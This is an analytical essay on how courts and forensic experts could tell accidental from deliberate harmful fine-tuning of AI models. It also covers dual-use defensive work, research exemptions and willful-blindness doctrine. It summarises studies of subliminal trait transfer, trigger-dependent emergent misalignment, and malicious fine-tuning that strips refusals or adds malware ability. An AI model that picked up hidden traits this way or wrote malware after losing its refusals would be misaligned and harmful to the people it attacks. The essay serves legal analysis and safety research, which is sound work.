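A careful reader could find the flaws in the insecure code used in those experiments. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which a reader would find nothing. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as loving owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the lists. The student often acquired the trait, but a control student trained on numbers from a model without it did not. They also passed on misalignment this way.

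van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to other preferences. In one test with a Qwen model, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student whose teacher favored Trump did so in about 78%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell numbers produced by a teacher with a trait from control numbers. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

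A trainer who had another model write his training examples could unknowingly pass on a bad trait that someone else had given that model. A trainer with a bad aim could also pass on a trait deliberately and show investigators a dataset that contains only numbers. But both explanations require conditions that an expert can check. Cloud and colleagues did not see traits transfer when the model that wrote the examples and the model trained on them came from different base models. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in a Ministral model.

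Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depended on the width of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the standing instructions changed. In one case, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in 13% with no instructions. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but many people who fine-tune open-weight models use LoRA and leave the default instructions in place.

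A specialized method may also find information in the data that a reader would miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to approximately recover the teacher's instructions, even from data that failed to change the student. An examiner could use such a method to test a claim that a purchased dataset carried a hidden trait. However, these experiments passed on preferences and general misbehavior, and they do not show that a model can learn to write working malware from lists of numbers.

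### Testing for an accident

The prosecutor's expert can start by comparing the model with an ordinary fine-tune of the same base model. Schreiber and Goldstein made this kind of comparison, counting a model as emergently misaligned only if it did significantly worse than the same model trained on *secure* code. For the Cardiff case, the expert could train 20 adapters on other harmless programming exercises, with the same number of examples and the same settings as the tutor. If the base model complies with 2% of malware requests, the 20 comparison models with between 12% and 35%, and the tutor with 28%, then training on harmless exercises is enough to explain the tutor's rate.

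If the tutor's model complies with 88% of the requests, something other than ordinary fine-tuning probably explains it. An ordinary run would have only a 1 in 21 chance, a little under 5%, of scoring highest of the 21 models. That result would show that his data was unusual, but not that he knew or wanted it to be. The comparison also becomes less reliable the more the training settings differ, since Qi and colleagues found that settings alone can change how much safety a model loses.

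The expert can test whether particular examples mattered by retraining the model without them. Say 200 of the exercises look like pieces of malware. She removes them, retrains several times with different random starting points, and compares the results with runs that leave out 200 random exercises. If the model stops producing malware only when the suspect exercises are removed, they were probably responsible. She then has to find out whether the man wrote them himself or they came with a public dataset.

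A small change after retraining is harder to interpret. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Retraining without a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Leaving out the 20% that they calculated to be most influential lowered the rate only to about 40%, because the remaining examples were enough to cause most of the misalignment. Training on 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. The expert should therefore remove all the suspect examples at once, because removing only a few might wrongly suggest that those examples were harmless.

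She should also be careful in deciding which examples to suspect. Paulo and colleagues found that removing the examples a safety classifier rated most harmful hardly changed the result. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise checks its rankings of influential examples by retraining. Such rankings can be much more accurate for one model than another. When Reddy and colleagues compared random pairs of insecure and secure examples, their method gave the insecure one the higher score 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model.

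The quality of the tutor's malware matters as much as how often the tutor writes it. Losing refusals exposes abilities the base model already had, while training on malware should make the model better at writing it. The expert can compare the tutor's malware with what the 20 ordinary models produce when they comply. If the tutor's programs work three times as often, weakened refusals cannot explain the difference, although training on ordinary code might explain part of it. She should also test other subjects. A tutor that writes expert malware but still refuses to help with fraud looks more like the product of deliberate training than one that no longer refuses harmful requests of any kind.

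This pattern has exceptions in both directions. Openly harmful training can have broad effects, as it did when Qi and colleagues used only 100 examples. Harm that appears only in response to certain words can arise without anyone planning it, even though it may look like a planted trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The expert should also check that the model has not simply become worse at answering, because a loss of general ability can look like misalignment (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

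The man's response when he learned about the malware can also help distinguish accident from design. He could have tried some fairly easy repairs. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. In the cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment after training on insecure code, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before it appeared, so an earlier checkpoint may be nearly as useful and much safer. Taking the tutor down and retraining it would fit an accident, while leaving it up and starting to advertise to people who wanted malware would suggest that he welcomed the result and would be evidence of what he knew from then on.

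A developer who tries to repair a model and fails may still have acted honestly. In tests by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data raised its rate of the most harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and adding 500 safety examples to the data lowered the rate only to 19.7%. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o model on 10,000 examples of good behavior. It then did almost perfectly on the standard questions, but misaligned answers were still several times as common when instructions resembled its earlier coding data. A developer who ran only the standard tests could sincerely have believed the problem was fixed.

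## Telling defensive and dual-use work from prohibited work

The Cardiff man's defense is that he never meant his tutor to write malware. Other trainers will admit they wanted their model to do what it does, but say their purpose was to protect people. Security companies train models to attack their own customers' networks, with permission, and charities help build models that recognize child abuse images. Such work is dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and harmful applications. Comparing the model with ordinary fine-tunes won't help, because nobody claims its abilities are an accident. A court has to decide whether the protective aim is genuine and, if it is, whether the law excuses the trainer, since some laws excuse only certain people.

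### What lawful and prohibited projects share

Drug companies want to know early whether a compound would poison patients. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes models trained on public databases, such as Tox21, to predict damage to the liver, heart or genes. Given one compound that dangerously affects heart rhythm and one that doesn't, some models would tell which is which more than 90% of the time. Someone looking for poisons could use the same models with the same accuracy.

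*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company whose system proposed new drug molecules and penalized any it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of new technology, the researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the system proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents. Nobody made any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the system, but not how toxic the new molecules were.

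An investigator who seized the molecule database and the generating code, but not the scoring rule, could not have told this search from ordinary drug design. She would have needed the rule used during the run, just as the examiner in the Leeds case needed the sign of *λ*. But the rule shows only what the researchers told the system to look for. The conference invitation is better evidence of why they did it, because it came before the search.

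Malware detectors learn from large collections of real malware, so it is normal for an antivirus company to store a million samples. But a person building a detector often doesn't need malware that works. EMBER, a public dataset from 2018, contains measurements of 1.1 million programs but not the programs themselves. SOREL-20M, from 2020, includes about 10 million malware files, disarmed so that they won't run. Someone who insisted on training with working samples when disarmed ones would have been enough should be able to explain why.

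The type of model is also evidence. A detector classifies programs, so someone who says they were building one has to explain why they trained a model that writes code. They may have a good explanation, since defenders sometimes train a second model to disguise malware, find out which disguises fool the detector, and add those samples to the detector's training data. An examiner can check whether the disguised samples ever reached a detector. If the samples were only stored, the explanation is much weaker.

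The type of model matters even more with abuse images, because a classifier can label pictures but can't generate them. Training a classifier requires real abuse images, but a genuine developer can usually leave them with an organization that holds them lawfully. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office's database of known abuse images contains millions of files. Researchers can also do a lot of work without looking at the images. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image models. He compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images. Child protection organizations checked the matches for him and confirmed more than 1,000. Someone who keeps a private collection "to train a filter" has taken a risk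 that genuine developers go to some trouble to avoid.

### Training a model for harm in order to measure it

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a hostile trainer could make it, because anyone would be able to fine-tune it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to perform as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats and on hacking challenges.

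The fine-tuned model was less capable in both areas than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its own "High" risk level. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but not by enough to change what was already available. OpenAI considered these findings when deciding to release the original model.

The researchers fully intended to make the model more dangerous. They chose the data and rewards for that purpose, tested whether they had succeeded, and called their method "malicious fine-tuning". Much of the evidence that would convict the man in Leeds is present here, including a written statement of aim. But the researchers did not intend anyone to use the model to cause harm. OpenAI had a written policy of assessing such risks before release, outside experts reviewed the method, and the company published the findings while keeping the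 fine-tuned weights to itself. The comparison with other open-weight models also fits a protective aim. A person planning an attack might compare models to choose the best one, but he would have little reason to work out how much a new release adds to what existing models can already do.

An offense that required only knowledge, like the one in Tennessee's original bill, could make these researchers criminals. Lawmakers faced the same problem earlier with chemicals and hacking tools.

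### How laws on chemicals and hacking tools draw the line

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Because the definition depends on purpose rather than a list of chemicals, it covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it for a prohibited purpose, while still allowing a waterworks to store chlorine.

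The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", which gives a court something to measure. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent but could not justify a truckload. The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 accordingly requires courts to consider types and quantities when deciding what a person intended.

The Convention does not apply to model weights because they are not chemicals, but a legislature could borrow its criterion. "Types" would transfer easily, since a model that predicts toxicity is a different type from one that designs toxic molecules. "Quantities" is harder to apply because one copy of a model is as useful as a thousand. The nearest equivalents are probably how much specialized data the trainer used, whether he kept training after the model could serve his stated purpose, and how many people received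 it.

Under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, liability for a tool depends on both its design and the person's intent. Article 6 covers a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, and requires that the person who makes or distributes it intends someone to use it for such a crime. According to the explanatory report, this wording was a compromise. The drafters thought that covering only tools designed exclusively for crime would make the offense too hard to prove, but they did not want to cover every tool and rely on intent alone. Article 6 expressly excludes work such as authorized testing from liability. States can opt out of most of the article.

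Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, liability depends almost entirely on intent. Any program or data can qualify, however ordinary. The section covers making and supplying tools, and also obtaining one to use for computer misuse. A man who downloads a standard coding model to help him break into his employer's network may therefore commit the offense as soon as he downloads it. Article 6 would not cover him, because nobody designed the model primarily for crime.

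Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, the decision to prosecute depends partly on the tool itself. Prosecutors should consider whether its developer made it primarily for crime, whether legitimate sellers offer it, and whether many people use it lawfully. These questions suit commercial software but work badly for a custom adapter, which has one maker, no market and perhaps one user. A security tester who fine-tunes his own model will therefore look more suspicious than a colleague who buys a similar product.

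Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making or obtaining programs whose purpose is to commit them. Several people, including the head of a security company and a university lecturer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the section made it a crime for them to use normal testing tools. In May 2009, the court declined to take up their complaints because the section, properly read, did not expose them to punishment. It covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the aim of committing such crimes, and that aim must also show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising plainly directed at illegal use. Being useful to criminals is not enough. A tester who obtains real malware to check a customer's defenses is not guilty either, because he isn't preparing a crime.

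The German reading suits fine-tuning fairly well because a training run leaves outward signs of its purpose. A court could examine the dataset, the reward and the sales page before it considered anyone's private thoughts, and a developer whose general coding model became popular with criminals would be protected. The reading would give less protection to work like OpenAI's. A model deliberately trained to attack computers would show a harmful aim in its design, so the researchers would have to rely on the second part of the court's reasoning and argue that they were not preparing a crime.

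### Defenses for research and testing

Under hacking-tool laws like these, a protective aim usually means the defendant lacked the required intent, and the prosecution has to prove otherwise. Under the UK's new image-generator offenses, a defendant may instead have to prove a defense.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46B for child abuse image generators and section 66J for intimate image generators. Both sections protect a person who acted "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime" or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. A separate defense covers Ofcom and people who assist it with its online safety work. The crime-prevention defense is not limited to the police and does not require permission, so an independent researcher who adapted a generator to help build a detector for its images could plausibly rely on it if he could prove that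 this was his purpose.

He would face more legal risk once he used the generator, because making an abuse image is a separate offense under the Protection of Children Act 1978, with a maximum sentence of ten years. That Act's own crime-prevention defense applies only if making the image was *necessary* for that purpose. He could therefore have a defense for the model but not for an image he made to show that it worked. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warned that testers risked committing an offense even if they produced an illegal image by accident.

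Courts are also wary of people who say they were doing research. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer said he had abuse images on his computer for academic work. The High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possessing such images, but said courts could treat the claim with some skepticism. The question was whether the defendant was a real researcher with no alternative or was using research as a pretense. The magistrate had rejected the lecturer's claim, and the High Court did not disturb that finding.

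The government's answer for AI is to authorize particular testers. Since June 29, 2026, ministers have had the power to make regulations that give those testers a defense. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that existing law either blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce this material or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make breaking the conditions an offense punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations but not each authorization. The power alone does not protect testers, who need an authorization under regulations that are in force before they start.

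She should also check which offenses the authorization covers. Section 112 lists section 46A and the offense of creating an intimate image, but omits section 66I, the offense of making an intimate image generator, though ministers can add it. Authorization could therefore give a tester a defense if she produced intimate images with someone else's model. If she fine-tuned a model herself to find out how easily it would learn to make them, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking, she would need to rely on section 66J or prove that she took all reasonable steps against misuse.

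For child abuse images, it is unclear whether worst-case fine-tuning counts as testing. The defense can extend to anything done "in connection with" testing whether technology may be used to create prohibited material, which is broad enough to include fine-tuning. But the factsheet's only example is letting organizations *possess* a generator to find out what it can do. A tester who plans to train one should ask for an authorization that explicitly covers training.

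The EU's exception is shorter and less certain. Under Recital 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the ban on systems that generate child abuse material should not prevent activities for which national law provides a "without right" defense. Its examples include red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, when the aim is to assess whether the system complies with the ban. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a defense, so testers must check what the criminal law in their own country allows. The red-teaming example would fit a provider checking its safeguards better than an academic studying how quickly fine-tuning can destroy them. The academic may not need the exception under the AI Act, which largely excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but that exclusion is not a defense to a charge under national criminal law.

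Recital 13 does not mention red-teaming for intimate images of adults. Testers in that area have the simpler option of using pictures of adult volunteers who have explicitly consented, which has no equivalent for child abuse images.

### Who falls outside the defenses

The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the government will authorize "a small number of organisations" under strict conditions. Keeping the number small makes sense because images or models could leak from each extra tester, and the work can harm the people who do it.

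But the scheme seems likely to leave out most university groups, independent researchers and journalists. It may also exclude a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for school photographers and wants to check that it has not weakened the safeguards. Fees could deter some who would otherwise qualify. These exclusions matter because, as AISI acknowledges, checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Large developers are well placed to test their own models, but outsiders who study hosting sites may be the first to notice how other people have modified those models after release.

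An outsider who finds a suspicious adapter can report it to the Internet Watch Foundation or the police without running it. He can also study descriptions, file fingerprints and download counts, or offer to assist Ofcom. AISI calls the methods that most companies have had to use so far "indirect and imperfect", and studying an adapter without running it has the same weakness. If he does run it, he could face a prison sentence even if he takes every precaution that ministers impose on an authorized tester. An authorized tester who ignores one of those precautions might only pay a fine. Prosecutors may decide that charging a careful researcher is not in the public interest, but he can't know that in advance.

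Independent work on malware is safer in this respect, because nobody in the UK needs a license to build an attack tool and prosecutors must prove criminal intent.

### A test for claims of defensive purpose

Someone judging such a claim can look for five signs of genuine protective work. None is a legal requirement in itself, and a determined liar can fake any of them.

| Sign | What genuine work tends to leave | How to fake it | How to check |
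|---|---|---|---|
| A documented reason from before the run | A client's contract, a research proposal, an email that asks a specific question | Backdate a memo, or write a respectable plan as cover | Find copies that other people held at the time; compare the plan's question with the runs |
| Proportionate data and scale | Disarmed or synthetic samples where they would do; training that stops once the question has an answer | Split a large project into small runs, or use several accounts | Add up all the runs and bills; see what he did after he had his answer |
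| Containment | An isolated machine, a short list of people with access, a date for deletion | Use the same precautions to hide the model from the police | Look for private copies; ask whether colleagues could inspect the work |
| Oversight | A reviewer who understood the project and could stop it | Recruit friends, or mislead a real ethics board | Interview the reviewers; compare what they approved with the configuration file |
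| Limited release | Published findings without the weights, or weights for vetted people only | Stage a leak, or "vet" customers by checking that they have paid | Count the refusals; follow the payments and upload accounts |

The most useful evidence is evidence that would have been hard to arrange in advance, such as an email on a client's server from a month before the training run. Containment is weak evidence by itself, because criminals such as drug gangs also encrypt their files. It is more persuasive when combined with oversight, because a careful researcher would keep the model from strangers but show it to a skeptical reviewer.

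Missing signs of legitimate work need as much care as those that are present. A hobbyist who finds security flaws at weekends has no ethics board, and many honest researchers keep poor notes. If the prosecution must prove intent, it can't do so just by pointing out that nobody supervised him, but the lack of oversight or records may lose him the case where he must prove his purpose, as under section 46B. Researchers who expect to rely on that defense should write down their reasons and send them to somebody else before they start.

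The test applies to each training run, not to the person's career, because a real job can provide cover for prohibited work. Suppose an antivirus researcher has a plan, which his manager approved in March, to generate 500 disguised malware samples and retrain the company's detector on them. The detector stops improving after 400. In May, he trains the generator again at home, produces 20,000 more samples, and tests them only against three products that his company doesn't sell. The plan is genuine, but it explains only the March run, so a prosecutor who wants to charge him should start with the May run.

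## Proving knowledge and willful blindness

A developer in Ohio fine-tunes an open-weight image model for online clothing shops. A shopper uploads a photo of herself, and the model shows her wearing the shop's clothes. The developer trained it partly on lingerie catalogs, and anyone who types a short request can make it show the person in the photo naked. The training record contains no evidence that the developer wanted this. She releases version 1 in March and version 2 in June.

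Suppose her state makes it an offense to knowingly supply a model that generates sexual images of real people without their consent. The prosecutor has to prove that when she supplied the model, she knew what it could do or had avoided finding out in a way the law treats as knowledge, but he doesn't have to prove her purpose.

### Evidence that the developer knew

Her own test results are a good place to start. Say an automatic test in May sent 500 requests to version 2, and 70 of them produced nude pictures of the person in the photo. The results file shows that the information existed, but the prosecutor also has to show that she was aware of it. A login to the results page helps a little, but people open many things they don't read. Evidence that she reacted to the results helps much more, such as a message to a colleague about "the nudity number" or a change to the filter an hour later.

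Complaints raise the same problem. The law blog GW Thompson Law asks whether a tip-off that an exporter may never have read can prove that the exporter "knew" it was breaking the law. The tip-off alone shouldn't be enough, since people learn nothing from an email they haven't read. But if the developer normally answered customers within a day and left only the emails about nudity unopened, she probably had some idea of what was in them.

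Warnings from colleagues or from the host usually count for more, because she had reason to read and believe them. A specific warning, such as "Version 1 undresses people, see the three examples attached", is stronger evidence than "People could misuse this", because it told her what the model does. The general warning is true of almost any image model, so it shows at most that she was aware of a risk. A host may also have kept a dated copy of its warning and a record of her clicking to acknowledge it.

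A further release after such a warning is often the most damaging evidence. Each release is a new act of supply, so a warning in April cannot show what she knew in March, but it can show what she knew in June. If version 2 included a repair that she sincerely believed had worked, she did not know that it still undressed people. If it included only faster processing and some new backgrounds, she has little left to say. (If she has employees, the law may or may not let a prosecutor add together what each of them knew.)

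### Knowing the model and knowing the user

Some offenses also require knowledge of what another person will do with the model, and evidence about the model does not prove that. Suppose 10,000 people download version 2, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it to humiliate somebody. The chance that at least one of them will do so is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

The developer could be practically certain that someone will abuse the model and still have no reason to suspect any particular customer. Whether that general knowledge could make her an accomplice is a separate question. A single message can give her reason to suspect one customer, for example if he asks whether the model works on photos of his ex-wife taken from a distance.

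Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability can amount to knowledge of a fact, but a person knows that her conduct will cause a result only if she is practically certain that it will. A comment to the Code explains that the high-probability rule is meant for matters of "existing fact" and not for results, which are still in the future when the person acts.

A prosecutor who relies on high probability should choose a fact that was already true when the developer released the model, such as version 2's ability to undress people. A man's present plan to harass his ex-wife with the model is also an existing fact, but the harassment itself is not, because it hasn't happened yet.

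### The deep fryer case

Sometimes a developer has no test results because she deliberately avoided producing them. The US Supreme Court's main decision on this kind of willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer.

The French company SEB had patented a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. In 1997 a US competitor, Sunbeam, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents, but did not tell him where the design came from. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Pentalpha learned of the lawsuit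 the next month and then sold the fryer to two more retailers.

SEB then sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, which the Court held requires knowledge that the induced acts are infringement. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until April 1998, and SEB had no direct evidence that it had. The Court still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, because the jury could have found it willfully blind. That requires two things:

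1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

On the first part, Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's technology worth copying. Its president, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for other countries usually lack US patent markings. On the second part, the most revealing fact was his silence toward the lawyer. The Court could not imagine any motive for it except to be able to deny knowledge later.

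The Ohio developer could do much the same by hiring an outside safety tester to check the model but hiding the lingerie pictures and the complaints from the tester. A clean report would then be evidence against her.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk". The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk can be well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent to a risk without trying to stay ignorant. A developer is reckless if she sees a substantial risk that her model undresses people in images and releases it anyway. To be willfully blind, she must think that it probably does and take steps to avoid confirming it.

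### The car from Tijuana

English courts had established the doctrine of willful blindness by the end of the nineteenth century, and the best-known American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because the offer "didn't sound right." Jewell checked the glove box, the trunk and the space under the front seat. He noticed a gap in the trunk but did not investigate it. A secret compartment behind the trunk held 110 pounds of marijuana. According to an agent, Jewell said he had found nothing and so assumed that the border officers wouldn't either.

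The trial judge told jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, provided his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction. It reasoned that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of, and it relied on the *Model Penal Code*'s high-probability rule. The judges also agreed that a courier has to know he is carrying a controlled drug but doesn't have to know which one. By the same reasoning, the Ohio developer would have to know that her model undresses real people but wouldn't have to know which people.

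Four judges dissented in an opinion by Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court. They thought the jury instruction had left out the most important parts of the *Model Penal Code* rule, which requires awareness of a high probability that a fact exists and makes an exception for someone who actually believes it does not. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may be determined not to learn what is inside before he gets home, but he is entirely innocent unless he thinks it probably contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now includes both parts and also requires that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth.

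*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that its test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. State prosecutors may have less to prove. The *Model Penal Code* does not require any act of avoidance, so awareness of a high probability may be enough in a state that follows it closely.

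It is less clear whether declining to look counts as a deliberate action. Jewell did little more than stop searching, and one of the appeals court decisions cited in *Global-Tech* accepted an intentional failure to investigate. But *Global-Tech* faulted the lower court's test for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. A prosecutor has a stronger case with evidence that the trainer changed her normal behavior, such as canceling a test or telling a colleague to stop sending reports.

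### Looser standards in export law

US export law uses the word "knowledge" more broadly. Since 1996, the Export Administration Regulations have defined it to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. Avoidance is therefore one way to prove knowledge, while *Global-Tech* requires it. The definition also covers future events, so an exporter can "know" what a customer will do next year without being practically certain of it.

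The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these rules, applied the definition to AI training in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025). The statement covers models trained for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company may need a license to supply advanced chips for this training if it knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy applies to chips sold to cloud companies and to changes in who uses chips already abroad. It also covers any "support" or contract work by US persons that may assist the training. An American engineer who fine-tunes an open-weight model for a foreign intelligence agency could need a license even if she never exports a chip.

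BIS warned exporters that they may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements. It published 11 new red flags the same day, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025). One is a customer that refuses to say where it is headquartered, and another is a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is buying.

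WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) advised that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger license requirements. That is plausible for the general facts in the guidance, since a chip supplier could hardly claim after May 2025 not to know that a customer's secrecy was a warning sign. But the guidance could not show that the supplier knew a particular customer was secretive, so the government would still need evidence about that sale.

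The May 2025 statement is probably still current. BIS issued it as guidance, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as adopted. In November, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of chip controls from January 2025 that it had never enforced, but the statement was not part of that rule.

The rescission came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in the same countries. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to the export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centers already providing this much computing power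 have 90 days to get a license, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The new rule is much easier to enforce because the government has to prove knowledge of who the data center's customers are and how much computing power they get, which contracts and bills can show, rather than knowledge of what a model was for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most fine-tuning needs far less, so the May 2025 statement, which sets no minimum, is more relevant to a small project with a military customer.

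### "Cause to suspect" in the UK

The UK's section 46A is looser still, since a person who possesses or supplies a child abuse image generator cannot plead ignorance if he had "cause to suspect" what it was. A suspicion can fall well short of a belief that something is highly probable. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that "reasonable cause to suspect", in a law against funding terrorism, does not even require actual suspicion. It is enough that the information the defendant had would have made a reasonable person suspicious. Section 46A omits the word "reasonable", but a court would probably take a similar approach.

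| Standard | What the person must have thought | Is deliberate avoidance required? | Effect of an honest belief that the fact was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global-Tech* | The fact was highly probable | Yes | No willful blindness |
| *Model Penal Code* rule | The fact was highly probable | No | No knowledge |
| US export rules | The fact, or a future event, was highly probable | No, but it is evidence of awareness | The definition does not mention it |
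| Recklessness | There was a substantial and unjustifiable risk | No | Not reckless, if the belief left no awareness of the risk |
| UK "cause to suspect" | Nothing, if the information would have made a reasonable person suspicious | No | No defense if there was cause to suspect |

### Four trainers who didn't look

The invented Ohio offense shows how the *Global-Tech* test would apply to four other people. Each released a model that generates sexual images of real people, and each denies having known that it did.

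A man trains a model on 80,000 scraped pictures in a folder whose name describes stolen nude photos of celebrities. He never opens the folder, but he typed its name into his configuration file, so he must have read it, and a jury could infer that he believed it. Still, few people look through 80,000 pictures, and he may never look at any of his datasets. He is plainly reckless but probably not willfully blind, because he took no step to stay ignorant. The evidence of willful blindness would be stronger if his software normally displayed a sample of each dataset and he had disabled that feature for this one. Under the *Model Penal Code* rule, the folder's name alone might be enough to prove knowledge.

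Suppose a woman plans to test five checkpoints of an image model. The first produces nude pictures of real people in 60 of 200 trials. She reads the result, cancels the other four tests, continues training on the same data and releases the fifth checkpoint. She meets both parts of the willful blindness test. The first result gave her every reason to think that the later checkpoints would do the same, and she deliberately canceled the remaining tests. She might say that she was saving money, but that is hard to believe if each test cost $3 and the training cost $900. She would have a good defense if she had removed the pictures responsible from the training data before continuing and sincerely believed that this had solved the problem.

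A man who runs an image-generation website has switched off the logs that record customers' requests. If he did so when the site opened, because he had promised his customers privacy, he does not meet the test for willful blindness. If he did so the day after his host sent him three examples of nude pictures made on the site, he probably meets it with respect to his customers' behavior. The prosecutor doesn't need the doctrine to prove that he knew what the model could do, because he had learned that from the examples. Deleting old logs that he had already read would suggest actual knowledge, because it would hide from the police facts he already knew.

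A hobbyist trains an adapter on fantasy portraits, uploads it and never tests it for anything. He meets neither part of the willful blindness test, because he did not think it likely that the adapter made sexual images and took no steps to avoid finding out. He may have read Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but that would make him aware of a general risk, not of a high probability that his own adapter was affected. He may be negligent, though perhaps not if nothing in his data or results should have worried him.

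### Objections to the doctrine

Kennedy had not changed his mind by 2011, when he was the only justice to dissent in *Global-Tech*. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He argued that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that willfully blind people are always as guilty as those who know, and asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly arranges perjury.

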